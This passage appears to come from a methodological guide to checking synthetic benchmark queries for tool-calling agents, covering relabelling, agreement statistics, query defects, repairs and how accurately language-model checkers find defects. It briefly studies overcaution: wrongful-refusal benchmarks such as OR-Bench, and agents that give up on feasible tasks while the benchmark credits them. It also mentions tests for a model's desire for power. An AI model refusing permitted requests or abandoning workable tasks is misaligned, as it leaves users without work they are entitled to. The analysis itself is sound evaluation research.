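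The blind readers had a harder job because they first had to notice that something was wrong, and they could miss a real error. A disagreement is therefore a reason to recheck the item, not proof that the label is wrong. But 88% agreement among people who know the label doesn't mean that others would choose the same label on their own.

A relabelling step described as independent may still show the checker the original label. To produce the data for *FormalRx*, Claude Sonnet 4 introduces an error of a particular type into a correct mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The same model then reclassifies the error. This check removed about 7% of the altered statements that compiled, leaving 52,521 of 56,673. The paper calls the step independent, but its appendix says the model receives the first label and assesses whether it is right. A model that checks its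 own work may also repeat its own misunderstandings.

Wang and colleagues report that 196 of 200 labels (98%) were correct in a manual check, and that most of the mistakes were between neighbouring types. The rates were lower in a separate study, where Lean experts judged the generation step correct in 188 of 240 cases (78%) and the relabelling step correct in 207 of 240 (86%). For relabelling, the experts also assessed the location of the error, the explanation and the proposed correction, which probably accounts for some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result.

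Claude Sonnet 4 was also tested on the finished benchmark, this time without the label or the correct Lean version. It gave the recorded error type only 34% of the time. This suggests that a blind relabeller would agree with the labels less often than the 98% from the manual check. It doesn't mean that 66% of the labels are wrong, because the task was harder when the model could compare the altered Lean statement only with the original problem in ordinary language.

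A team that relabels SAP-style queries should preferably use a different model from the one that generated them. The team should also let the model answer "none of these" or "two classes fit", because a forced choice hides the queries that need attention.

### Reading the disagreements in a confusion table

A confusion table compares the intended class with the class that the relabeller chose. Here is an invented one for 300 queries, 100 from each of three SAP classes:

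| Intended class | Relabelled multi-intent | Relabelled explicit | Relabelled implicit | Relabelled single-intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-intent | 78 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Explicit multi-step | 15 | 84 | 1 | 0 |
| Implicit multi-step | 0 | 2 | 63 | 35 |

Overall agreement is 75%, and the disagreements have at least two causes. The relabeller labelled 35 implicit queries single-intent, presumably because they didn't seem to need a second tool. If those labels are right, the queries' reference sequences also contain too many tools, which relabelling won't fix. The 35 disagreements between the multi-intent and explicit classes may come from phrases like "and then". A clearer definition could resolve many of those without changing the queries.

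A large number off the diagonal can also come from the relabeller's errors. In the main test of Liu and colleagues, when the assistant had made too little use of the user's information, the model judges labelled it as too much use in 26.6% of cases. The two blind human readers each recognized 94% of the cases of too little use in their sample. Before a team drops or relabels a whole group of queries, someone should read a few from each large cell of the table.

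### Human labels and agreement

The most expensive method is to have at least two people label the same queries independently, ideally without seeing the intended class. Their raw agreement can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others, because two people who nearly always choose the common class will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

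Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent recognizes that it can't complete a task and stops. To create such tasks, the researchers took tasks with a fixed set of tools from four existing benchmarks and had three language models solve them. They counted a tool as critical if it appeared in every successful solution, then removed the critical tools, which was supposed to make the task infeasible. This produced 1,036 tasks.

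Two people checked 283 of the tasks by looking for a way to complete each one with the remaining tools. They knew which tools were missing, so the check wasn't blind, but it required more than approving the label. They agreed on 95.8% of the tasks, but kappa was only 0.66. This is because they called almost every task infeasible, so chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement. Cheng and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, at 0.95. With six equally common classes, chance agreement would be only about 17%, and kappa would be much closer to the raw agreement.

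After the two people had discussed their disagreements, they confirmed 268 of the 283 tasks as infeasible. The rate was similar whether the pipeline had removed one tool (176 of 187, or 94%) or several (92 of 96, or 96%). The 15 failures had these causes:

- In eight tasks, another tool could do the same job. For example, the pipeline had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine.
- In two, the query already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. One of these removed a tool for finding a user's ID by email, although the user had already given the ID.
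- In the other five, the notes gave no clear reason.

A check on tool names alone could easily miss the first two causes. Three models may all choose the dictionary because it is the obvious tool, so their agreement doesn't show that they needed it. Cheng and colleagues suggest extending their method to recognize equivalent tools and to look for values already in the query.

### When the class decides the right answer

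If a query in the SAP benchmark is assigned to the wrong class, only the scores for individual classes change. Some other benchmarks use the class as the answer key, so a wrong class causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

The only correct response to a task labelled infeasible is to stop, so an agent that uses the wiki in place of the missing dictionary loses a mark for solving the problem. The human check suggests that about 5% of these tasks are feasible after all. If so, an ideal agent would continue on those tasks and be given an error rate of about 5%. The best pair of models in the study, one planning and the other carrying out the plan, continued on only 2.6%. It therefore probably gave up on at least half of the feasible tasks, and the benchmark counted each of these mistakes as a success.

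Tests of wrongful refusal have the same weakness. They use requests that sound dangerous but are safe, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count every refusal as an error. Suppose 5% of these "safe" requests are actually harmful. A model with perfect judgment would refuse those and get a wrongful refusal rate of 5%, while a model that answers everything would get 0% and look better.

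OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this kind, with 80,000 generated prompts. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each prompt was safe enough to include. Models that were too lenient would let in harmful prompts, while overly strict ones would remove safe prompts that sound alarming, which are the most likely to expose an overcautious model.

The benchmark also has a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, chosen because several leading models refused them. This kind of selection concentrates labelling errors, since good models should refuse the prompts that are really harmful. If 1% of the 80,000 prompts were harmful, those 800 prompts would be nearly enough to fill the hard subset. A team that selects prompts this way should have people recheck the labels afterwards, without telling them which prompts the models refused.

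In tests of a model's traits, the label marks which answer shows the trait. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate 154 datasets, many with yes-or-no questions about traits such as personality, political views or a desire for power. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels and rated the questions highly relevant.

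Even 90% may not be good enough for a rare trait. If a share $e$ of the labels is reversed at random and a model really shows the trait in a share $t$ of its answers, its measured score will be

$$t(1-e) + (1-t)e$$

If 10% of the labels are reversed, a model that shows a trait 5% of the time will appear to show it 14% of the time, and a true rate of 95% will appear as 86%. Reversed labels therefore pull every model's measured rate towards 50% and make the differences between models look smaller than they are. Not every label that a crowdworker disputes is reversed, though, because some questions may be ambiguous.

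Relevance needs a separate check, because a question can have the correct label and still hardly measure the trait. Someone who wants power would probably say yes to "I would like to have more influence over decisions at work", but so would many people who just have a bad manager. A reviewer who is shown the trait and asked only which answer matches it would approve this item. It would be better to show the reviewer the question first, without the trait, and ask what they would infer about someone who says yes.

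## Finding repeated, incomplete and inconsistent requests

A query can have a workable sequence and the right class but still ask for the same thing twice, leave out something the agent needs, or contradict itself. Bansal and colleagues look for these defects in their last automated check. Iskander and colleagues examine many of the same defects in more detail. Their September 2024 paper describes data from much older generators, but researchers still use its criteria.

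### Six criteria and how to test them

Iskander and colleagues studied two datasets made with ChatGPT, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. ToolBench items use real tools and require up to five calls each, while ToolAlpaca items require only one or two. The researchers had a 2023 version of ChatGPT check the training items against six criteria. The examples in this table come from the paper's tables and prompts, and the percentages are the shares of items that ChatGPT flagged.

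| Criterion | Example of a failure | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the text has every detail the tools need | The user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence: the requests belong together | The user wants details of NBA players and a Chuck Norris joke | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability: the tools can do what the user asks | The user wants a new email address, but the tools only list domains and fetch messages | 18.2% | 12.7% |
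| Parameter alignment: the calls take their values from the text | The user names a blog, but the call leaves the name empty | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency: the calls cover every request | The user wants a video made from images, but the call fetches trending videos | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality: no call is unnecessary | The user wants basketball news, but the calls also fetch trading news | 45.1% | 15.9% |
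| At least one failure | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

Correcting for ChatGPT's error rates on two samples of 50 human-labelled items would lower the totals to roughly 79% and 37%. Iskander and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to ToolBench's more complex requests and the unclear documentation of its real tools.

ChatGPT did poorly when asked directly whether a query was specific enough, missing almost two thirds of the vague queries in one sample. Iskander and colleagues therefore gave it the more concrete task of listing the values that the tools require, copying each one from the query, and writing "#missing" where the query doesn't give it. A query passes if nothing is missing.

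The test for parameter alignment adds a comparison. ChatGPT first extracts the values from the query, using only the names of the parameters. It then compares them with the values in the reference call, treating "17 March" and "17-3" as equal. There are four possible results for each parameter:

| Query | Reference call | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a value | Has the same value | No defect |
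| Gives a value | Has another value or none | The call is wrong |
| Gives no value | Has a value | The generator invented the value, unless it is a default or the agent can look it up |
| Gives no value | Has no value | No defect if the parameter is optional, otherwise the query is incomplete |

This is easier to check than a verdict of "not specific enough", because a reviewer can see which value is missing. But the prompt for specificity still leaves the model to decide which parameters are the "important parameters required for the API", which is a vague criterion. If the tool's documentation marks the required parameters, a program should supply that list instead.

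### Repeated requests

A generator can write a query whose two halves need the same call, such as "Show me expense R1234 and tell me what's in report R1234." This can happen when a path contains the same tool more than once, as in the shop task from Keren and colleagues, or contains two tools that do nearly the same thing.

The easiest check is a program that looks for two calls with the same tool and the same values. It should ignore a repeat if something in between could have changed the result, as when a user checks a balance, pays a bill and checks the balance again. It also shouldn't compare tool names alone. One prompt from Iskander and colleagues includes a user who wants Chuck Norris jokes about sports and then some about art. That query is valid even though it uses one tool twice. Bansal and colleagues flag "repeated tool references" for exclusion, which could remove queries like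 this one if their check ignores the values.

A program won't detect that two differently named tools do the same job, so a language model has to read their descriptions, as in the test for minimality.

Repeated queries make the benchmark count one ability several times, even if each query is sound on its own. To find copies, a program can replace all names, numbers and dates with placeholders and look for identical texts. It can then use embeddings to find queries that have similar meanings but different wording. Before dropping any query, the program should also compare the reference calls, because "if the date is before 2022" and "if the date is after 2022" have very similar embeddings but need different actions.

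*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* gives figures from which a reader can estimate how common near-copies are. It groups queries whose embeddings are close and reports the entropy of the groups. For $N$ queries in groups of sizes $c_1, c_2, \dots$, this is

$$H = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \log_2 c_i$$

The entropy of a set of $N$ queries reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when no query has a close neighbour. A set of 90 queries reached its maximum of 6.492 when the pipeline used several rounds of generation to make the queries different from each other. With one round, the entropy was 6.364, which fits one pair and two groups of three close neighbours, or 8 queries in total.

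By the same calculation, at most 13% of a sample of 1,793 queries from *APIGen* had a neighbour. The share must be higher in the full dataset of about 60,000 queries, because each query has many more possible neighbours.

Language models repeat values as well as wording in the queries they write. When the same researchers repeatedly asked a model for a TikTok username, 16 of 20 answers were "john_doe". An agent could do well on a test set with this kind of repetition by handling a few common values.

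Near-copies are useful for testing whether wording affects an agent, provided the team reports them as a group. But rewording can introduce new defects. To illustrate variety, the paper prints five queries for one call that looks up a software engineer's salary in Melbourne. One asks about "the general sentiment among current employees". A salary tool probably can't answer that, so this version seems to fail on solvability even though the original request was fine.

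### Incomplete requests

Some incomplete queries are obvious. In one ToolAlpaca item, the user asks whether any of the email addresses "in a list" are disposable, but the query doesn't include the list. A generator with the tools and values in its prompt can easily leave out details the agent needs, because the agent will see only the query text.

Other cases depend on the tool, like the missing currency in the SAP team's expense queries. Of the three queries that change expense R1234, only the explicit multi-step one mentions USD. Extraction would mark the currency as missing in the implicit and conditional ones, but that isn't always a defect:

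| Currency in the update tool | Query with USD | Queries without a currency |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, and the tool keeps the old currency | Complete | Complete |
| Required, and another tool can read it from the expense | Complete | Complete, but the reference sequence must include the reading tool |
| Required, and no tool can supply it | Complete | Incomplete |

A reviewer who tried to fix the implicit query by adding USD could turn it into a single-intent query, because the agent might no longer need to look anything up.

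All three queries may also fail to specify which expense to change, because R1234 is the ID of a report, which might contain several expenses. Extraction would reveal this only if the update tool has a separate parameter for the individual expense.

A checker should first find the missing required values and then work out where else the agent could get each one. For example, the SAP prompt "Send an email reminder to all suppliers invited to the Sapphire event" contains no names or addresses, but the system can look up the guest list. A default setting or the user's profile could fill other gaps. A query is defective only if the agent needs a value, can't get it anywhere, and the benchmark still requires it to act.

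### Inconsistent requests

The values in a query can contradict each other. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* mentions an end time before the start time, ten hotel guests in one room, and a business-class seat on a budget airline. Such contradictions usually arise when each value is chosen separately, so the paper's pipeline shows the language model the values already chosen for a call before asking for the next one.

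The easiest way to check dates and quantities is with a few rules in a program, such as requiring the check-out date to be later than the check-in date. These rules should flag queries for review instead of rejecting them, because a query that breaks a rule may still be valid. For example, a night shift can run from 22:00 to 06:00, and ten people can share one room in a hostel.

Requests that are unrelated but not contradictory are harder to judge. ChatGPT marked a ToolAlpaca query as incoherent because the user wanted to update an email address and change newsletter preferences, which most people would find normal. The coherence criterion also conflicts with the SAP team's multi-intent class, which requires independent requests. The prompt's example is "Show my direct reports and display the weather forecast." A team that uses both the criterion and the class should check multi-intent queries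 only for contradictions.

The query can also contradict its reference call, often because the query is incomplete. Iskander and colleagues found that calls were more likely to contain wrong values when the query was unspecific, presumably because the model had to invent values. In ToolBench, though, many calls had wrong values even when the query was specific.

One way to prevent this is to record where each value comes from. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, describe such a method for producing training conversations. (The name is a coincidence, and the method has no connection with the company.) Before filling in a call, their pipeline declares a source for each value:

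- the starting data, such as an existing order number
- the result of an earlier call
- an earlier message from the user
- the user's current message, if the value is new

The pipeline runs the calls first and writes the user's messages afterwards. It gives the language model a list of values that each message must contain. A program then checks that the values a later call will reuse appear in the text, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Few checks for a missing value could take less computation, but this one works only if the pipeline has the values before it writes the query.

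Tian and colleagues tested four recent language models on the same 500 plans. For 2.0% to 4.8% of the values, the declared source was unusable and the model had to find or invent a replacement. Each conversation had about eight values, so if the failures were independent, between 15% and 35% of conversations would contain at least one. The pipeline records each replacement and then tests the call, so a replacement is not necessarily a defect in the finished data.

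A request can contain every value in the reference call and still not match it, because the values may be in the wrong places. If the user wants to fly from Paris to Rome and the reference call books a flight from Rome to Paris, a text search will still find both cities. The action can be wrong too, so Tian and colleagues instruct their model not to write "follow" when the call is "unfollow".

### How common these defects are

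The automated figures for ToolBench describe training data, but people found similar problems in its test set. Iskander and colleagues had five annotators read 674 of the 1,100 test queries. The annotators judged 27.6% unspecific, 21.5% incoherent and 32.7% unsolvable, and a query could have more than one defect. The test set has no reference calls, so the other three criteria didn't apply. The annotators discarded the 37.7% of queries that were too flawed to fix easily and repaired others, which left 420.

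Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundAct*, give unusually full figures for a different kind of test item. Their benchmark places agents in a simulated room described in text and gives them tasks such as cleaning a table or moving a heavy box. The main difficulty is that the instruction doesn't mention everything that matters. For example, the agent may have to find a cloth first, or notice that the box is too heavy to lift alone. Language models wrote 2,100 candidate scenarios, which went through three stages of checks:

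| Stage | Scenarios checked | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that detect and correct errors | 2,100 | 296 (14.1%) |
| Review by two people | 1,804 | 286 (15.9%) |
| Attempts by an agent that knows the whole environment | 1,518 | 18 (1.2%) |

This left 1,500 scenarios, or 71% of the candidates. The most common errors in the first stage were references to objects under the wrong ID (32%) and impossible spatial relations (29%). The rules corrected 87.6% of all detected errors, ranging from 62% for a mixed group of other logical errors to 94% for contradictory object states, such as something being both open and closed.

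The human reviewers gave these reasons for rejecting scenarios that had passed the rules:

- 37.2% had an ambiguous or incomplete instruction.
- 31.6% were unsolvable, for example because the goal was out of reach.
- 22.4% were physically inconsistent.
- 8.8% had other problems.

Ambiguous or incomplete instructions were the most common reason for rejection, and accounted for about 6% of the scenarios that people reviewed. In one rejected example, the agent is told to move "the large box" to storage, but several boxes could count as large. The accepted counterpart asks for the heaviest box, which the agent can identify by comparing weights. Another rejected task tells the agent to clean "everything in the room", so it is unclear when the task is finished.

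Some inconsistencies seem to have survived all three stages. In one finished task that Wang and colleagues print, two agents that can each carry 9 kg have to move a 100 kg machine. The simulator lets them lift it together, apparently because it checks only whether the object is too heavy for one agent. An agent that added up the limits would conclude that the task was impossible, and the benchmark would count that answer as a failure. The solving agent in the third stage couldn't catch this, because it used the same simulator.

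Queries written by stronger models still need these checks. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that 20% to 50% of raw items typically failed at a given stage before the prompts and thresholds were tightened. People also rated 100 finished queries from each of three datasets on specificity, coherence, solvability and parameter alignment. The average pass rates across the four criteria were 87% for the paper's own data, 90% for ToolAce and 80% for *APIGen*.

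With an average pass rate of 87%, the share of defective queries could range from about 13%, if the failures always fell on the same queries, to 52%, if they never overlapped. The *APIGen* result is much worse than the 5% defect rate that Liu, Hoang and colleagues found when they inspected the dataset themselves. The two groups probably applied different standards, so defect rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers use the same criteria.

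### Repairing a query or removing it

Removing a flawed query is simple and can't introduce new mistakes. It makes sense when another candidate is easy to generate and the set has plenty of similar queries. Its main disadvantage is that it can change the planned mix of queries. In *GroundAct*, human reviewers accepted 91% of the simplest tasks but only 76% of those that required several agents, tools and planning, so removing rejected tasks without replacing them would leave the benchmark with a larger share of simple tasks.

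Iskander and colleagues repaired faulty queries because removing them all would have left too few. In one example, a user planning a family movie night asks for classic films on YouTube and a playlist of soundtracks, then for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. In the repaired version, someone learning to program asks for videos about C++, an MP3 of a particular video and the same three version numbers.

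Extensively rewriting a request keeps the number of requests the same, but the result is practically a new query and should go through every check again, including those for the sequence and class. A smaller repair is safer. For example, adding San Francisco to the weather request for "a specific location" fixes both the missing value and the mismatch with the reference call. If the text and the call give different dates, someone has to decide which is right. If no available tool can do what the user wants, removing the request is usually better.

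Repairing an item during generation can save a lot of work. Tian and colleagues retry only the call that failed and keep the rest of the conversation. Retries raised the share of conversations that passed the execution check from 54% to 89%, at an estimated cost of $0.49 per finished conversation. However, this check tests only whether the calls run. A language model judged whether the messages matched the calls, and Tian and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with its judgments.

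Automatic repairs can also hide a defect. When a *GroundAct* scenario refers to an object that doesn't exist, a rule replaces it with the existing object whose name is most similar. This works well for a spelling mistake, but if the room has two similar mugs, the rule could choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues report how many errors the rules corrected, but not how many of those corrections were right.

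Repeated attempts create another risk. Suppose a checker catches 80% of defective queries, and a repair model keeps rewriting one query without fixing it. The query has a 20% chance of passing the first time. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent, so the risk may be lower. A team should still limit the number of attempts and record which queries it repaired. It can then check whether those queries have more defects than the ones that passed on the first attempt.

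### Queries that are incomplete on purpose

Users often forget to mention details, so a benchmark may need incomplete queries to test whether an agent asks for them. Such a query is valid if the team records what is missing and counts asking for it as the right response. If the team instead pairs the query with a reference call that the agent should make immediately, the query is defective.

The easiest way to make an incomplete request is to start with a complete one and remove something. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* creates the full call, then withholds at least one required value from the text and marks it as intentionally absent. For example, "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" has no destination. A language model confirms that the query would otherwise justify the call and that the value is missing. The pipeline also removes other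 tools that might answer the incomplete request.

In this dataset, the expected response is to make no call, which doesn't distinguish an agent that asks for the destination from one that gives up. A better design also stores the agent's question and the user's answer. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) prompts a model to write a version of the request without certain values, a short question from the assistant, and a user reply that supplies the missing values. The reply has to use the values from the original calls, so the rest of the task stays the same.

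Tian and colleagues similarly might replace "report.pdf" with "that file", for example, remove the expected calls from that turn, and add a later turn in which the user gives the name. They then run the new version and keep it only if it has the same outcome as the original. This confirms that the task still works after the user answers, but not that the agent had to ask. If the folder contains only one file, an agent could reasonably list the contents and continue without asking.

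The choice of which detail to remove therefore matters. In the expense example, the new amount is a good choice because only the user knows it, while the currency is a poor one if the agent can read it from the existing expense.

The benchmark also needs a definition of asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request to the user for information, limits or permission that the task needs as asking, even if nobody answers. Expressing uncertainty doesn't count, nor does stopping without a question. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-point scale and gives the judge a list of the withheld values. To get the top score, an agent has to ask for all of them and then use the answers correctly in its calls.

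An agent that always asks a question would get a perfect score on a test set containing only incomplete queries. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports two results for its agent. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of the incomplete instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, including complete instructions. Teams that create incomplete queries by removing values already have the complete originals, so they can include both versions in the test set.

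Omissions that nobody recorded are much harder to notice from an agent's behaviour. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified queries to agents that research a question and write a report. Every agent most often answered without recognizing that anything was missing. When the agents noticed, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. A team therefore can't rely on agents' questions to reveal the incomplete queries that its checks missed.

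## How well language models catch defective queries

Most of the checks described so far rely on a language model's judgment at some point, but few teams have measured how often that judgment is right. Iskander and colleagues measured it for ChatGPT, which they had used to check two whole datasets against their six criteria. They labelled 50 items from each dataset by hand and compared these labels with ChatGPT's. The comparison shows how many defects the model missed and how many sound items it rejected.

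### A checker tested against people

The researchers themselves first labelled the same 20 ToolBench items, discussed their differences, and then divided up the rest. Their average kappa on those 20 items was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability, so the human labels are an imperfect standard too.

The checker was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Precision and recall in this table are for finding defects:

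| Criterion | ToolBench precision | ToolBench recall | ToolAlpaca precision | ToolAlpaca recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 70% | 84% | 75% | 86% |
| Coherence | 62% | 77% | 50% | 100% |
| Solvability | 70% | 78% | 75% | 50% |
| Parameter alignment | 63% | 92% | 74% | 80% |
| Sufficiency | 64% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Minimality | 95% | 63% | 88% | 57% |
| Any of the six | 89% | 95% | 74% | 90% |

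In the last row, an item counts as defective if people found at least one defect, and as rejected if ChatGPT flagged at least one. This explains the high recall in that row. The ToolBench figures imply that a defective item fails nearly three criteria on average, so ChatGPT had several chances to reject each one. It could miss an unnecessary call, for example, and still reject the item because the query was vague. A rejection also counted as correct if ChatGPT missed the real defect and flagged something harmless. False alarms add up too, because a sound item is accepted only if ChatGPT flags none of the six criteria.

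Some single-criterion figures come from very few items. For instance, the 100% recall for coherence in ToolAlpaca fits only if the sample contained one incoherent item.

### Asking for values instead of a verdict

The 84% recall for specificity came from the extraction task, in which ChatGPT lists the values that the tools need and marks the missing ones. When Iskander and colleagues simply asked whether each query was specific enough, recall was 36%.

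They also tried two methods for coherence. The direct prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, while the indirect one had ChatGPT go through the query sentence by sentence and decide whether each sentence plausibly followed the one before. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 50 ToolBench items:

| Criterion | Method | Defects caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Direct question | 9 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
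| Specificity | Extraction | 21 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Coherence | Direct score | 6 of 13 | 6 of 37 |
| Coherence | Sentence by sentence | 10 of 13 | 6 of 37 |

Asking ChatGPT directly whether a query was specific worked hardly better than guessing, since it flagged 36% of the vague queries and 28% of the specific ones. Extraction caught more than twice as many vague queries and added only two false alarms. For parameter alignment, extraction raised recall from 71% to 92% but lowered precision from 69% to 63%.

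The researchers seem to have compared the methods on the same items they used for the final results, which may make the winning prompts look slightly better than they are. The gain for specificity is too large for this to explain much of it.

Breaking a judgment into steps doesn't always help, though. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, wrote evaluation steps into their prompts and saw no improvement. Extraction may work better because the model has to look for a specific value to fill in, whereas a model following a list of steps can still give a vague overall verdict.

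### How many defects remain

An overall recall of 95% sounds like enough to clean a dataset, but the residual defect rate is much less impressive.

The overall ToolBench figures (86% accuracy, 89% precision and 95% recall) imply that ChatGPT missed two defective items and rejected five sound ones. Because of rounding, it could have caught anywhere from 39 to 42 defects. If it caught 40, the counts are:

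| | ChatGPT rejected | ChatGPT accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 2 |
| Sound | 5 | 3 |

Two of the five accepted items, or 40%, are still defective. The other possible counts also leave two defective items, out of three to six accepted. For ToolAlpaca, only one set of counts fits: ChatGPT caught 26 defects, missed 3, rejected 9 sound items and kept 12. Three of the 15 accepted items, or 20%, are therefore defective, a smaller share than for ToolBench even though recall was also lower.

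ChatGPT also rejected five of the eight sound ToolBench items. This is hard to see in the headline figures because so few items were sound. A checker that rejected all 50 items would have had 84% accuracy, 84% precision and 100% recall. Iskander and colleagues conclude that their method is "a reliable mechanism to identify problematic data instances", which seems too generous for ToolBench.

To predict what the checker would do with a different generator, it helps to replace precision, which changes with the share of defective queries, with $f$, the share of sound queries that the checker rejects. With $d$ as the share of generated queries that are defective and $r$ as the recall, the earlier formula becomes

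$$\text{residual defect rate} = \frac{d(1-r)}{d(1-r) + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

For the ToolBench example, $d$ is 42/50, $r$ is 40/42 and $f$ is 5/8, which gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06), or 40%.

This table keeps the same checker and varies only the generator:

| Defective before the check | Precision | Yield | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 89% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 21% | 11% |
| 30% | 40% | 28% | 5% |
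| 10% | 14% | 34% | 1.4% |

As the generator improves, the accepted set gets much cleaner, while the checker's precision drops from 89% to 14%.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning the number of defective queries for each sound one:

$$\text{odds after the check} = \frac{d}{1-d} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

The second fraction depends only on the checker. Here it is about 0.13, so the check reduces the odds that a query is defective roughly eightfold for any generator. When 84% of queries are defective, the odds start at more than five to one, and the check still leaves about two defective queries for every three sound ones.

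Improving the generator therefore helps more than the checker's recall might suggest. Halving the defects that the checker misses, from 4.8% to 2.4%, would lower the residual defect rate from 40% to 25%. Halving the share of defective queries instead, from 84% to 42%, would lower it to about 8% without changing the checker.

This comparison assumes that recall stays the same when the generator improves, which is probably too optimistic, because better models tend to make subtler mistakes. *AndroidFlux* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It uses Gemini Flash 3.0 to find the first error in the actions of agents that operate phones. Recall was 70% for errors made by a 2-billion-parameter model, but only 38% for those made by a 32-billion-parameter agent. If recall in the ToolBench example fell to 80% while the share of defective queries halved, the residual defect rate would be 28%, which is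 still better than 40% but much worse than 8%.

The samples are also very small. The 95% confidence interval for the residual defect rate is about 12% to 77% for the ToolBench example and 7% to 45% for ToolAlpaca. The ToolAlpaca sample may not be typical of its dataset, because ChatGPT flagged 35 of the 50 items (70%) compared with 45% of the whole training set, and random sampling would rarely produce a gap that large. The corrected defect rate of 37% given earlier for that dataset is therefore less certain too.

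### Newer models

Results from a 2023 model are weak evidence of what current models can do. But most newer studies check something other than test queries, and many don't report enough data to calculate a residual defect rate.

One that does is *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of medical questions and answers for training language models. A clinician read 60 generated items from an early version and rejected 10. Two recent Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, then judged the same items:

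| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors found | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Ambiguous questions found | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Unsafe recommendations found | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Hallucinations found | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Items rejected by the clinician that the model also rejected | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Items accepted by the clinician that the model also accepted | 33 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

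Both models missed at least half of the defects in every category, yet they rejected most of the items that the clinician had rejected. This is possible because the overall screen didn't use the categories and instead rejected any item that the model scored negatively on at least one of five criteria, such as safety or completeness. As with ToolBench, a checker may detect that an item is defective even if it can't reliably name the defect.

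The residual defect rates were low. The clinician had rejected one of the 34 items Gemini accepted (3%) and two of the 41 Gemma accepted (5%). Both models had lower recall than ChatGPT had on ToolBench, but only 17% of these items were bad to begin with. The models also rejected many good items. The clinician had accepted about two thirds of the items Gemini rejected and more than half of those Gemma rejected.

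These results depend on one clinician's opinion of 60 items, so a few different verdicts would change them considerably. They also don't show that the share of items a model flags is a good estimate of the share that are defective. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had both models screen 200 newly generated patient cases, Gemini flagged factual errors in 26% and Gemma in 8%.

A strong model can also be much too strict. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used GPT-5-Pro to check whether 200 generated texts followed their formatting instructions. It rejected 37. The researchers read 10 of the rejected texts and 10 of the accepted ones, and found that all 20 had followed the instructions. The checker's precision in that sample was therefore zero. With only 10 rejections sampled, its true precision could be as high as about 28%, but most of the 37 rejections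 were probably mistakes.

This is partly because the prompt told GPT-5-Pro to fail a text if it was uncertain. *AndroidFlux* instead tuned its checker to avoid false alarms, and reached 91% precision but only 51% recall. Its reasoning was that a missed error only makes the dataset smaller, while a false alarm would spoil the experiments that start from it. When a team filters test queries, however, a missed defect ends up in the benchmark, so it usually makes sense to accept more false alarms. There is a limit to how many are acceptable, particularly if they fall mostly on one class of query.

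False alarms matter most when defects are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for invented citations and assumes that 2% of citations are invented. At that rate, a tool that catches every invented citation but also flags 39% of the real ones produces 19 false alarms for each invented citation. Similarly, if only 2% of a generator's queries were defective, a person reviewing the checker's rejections might have to read many sound queries to find each defective one.

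*HALLMARK* also shows how errors in the human labels can favour an overly strict checker. An audit found that 27 papers labelled as invented were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and a Claude Opus model had flagged 8. Before the audit corrected the labels, each of these false flags would have counted as a correct detection.

### Accuracy figures that say little about recall

*ToolLoop* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes training data for tool use, with the language model Qwen-Max as the checker. Qwen-Max agreed with people on 94 of 100 items. This may not be better than the results above, because the paper does not report how many of the 100 items were defective. If 10 were defective and Qwen-Max missed six of them, agreement would still be 94%, but recall would be only 40%.

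Most of the six disagreements involved parameters. For example, Qwen-Max sometimes accepted a decimal where the tool required an integer. A program can catch every error of this kind, so a language model doesn't need to check for them.

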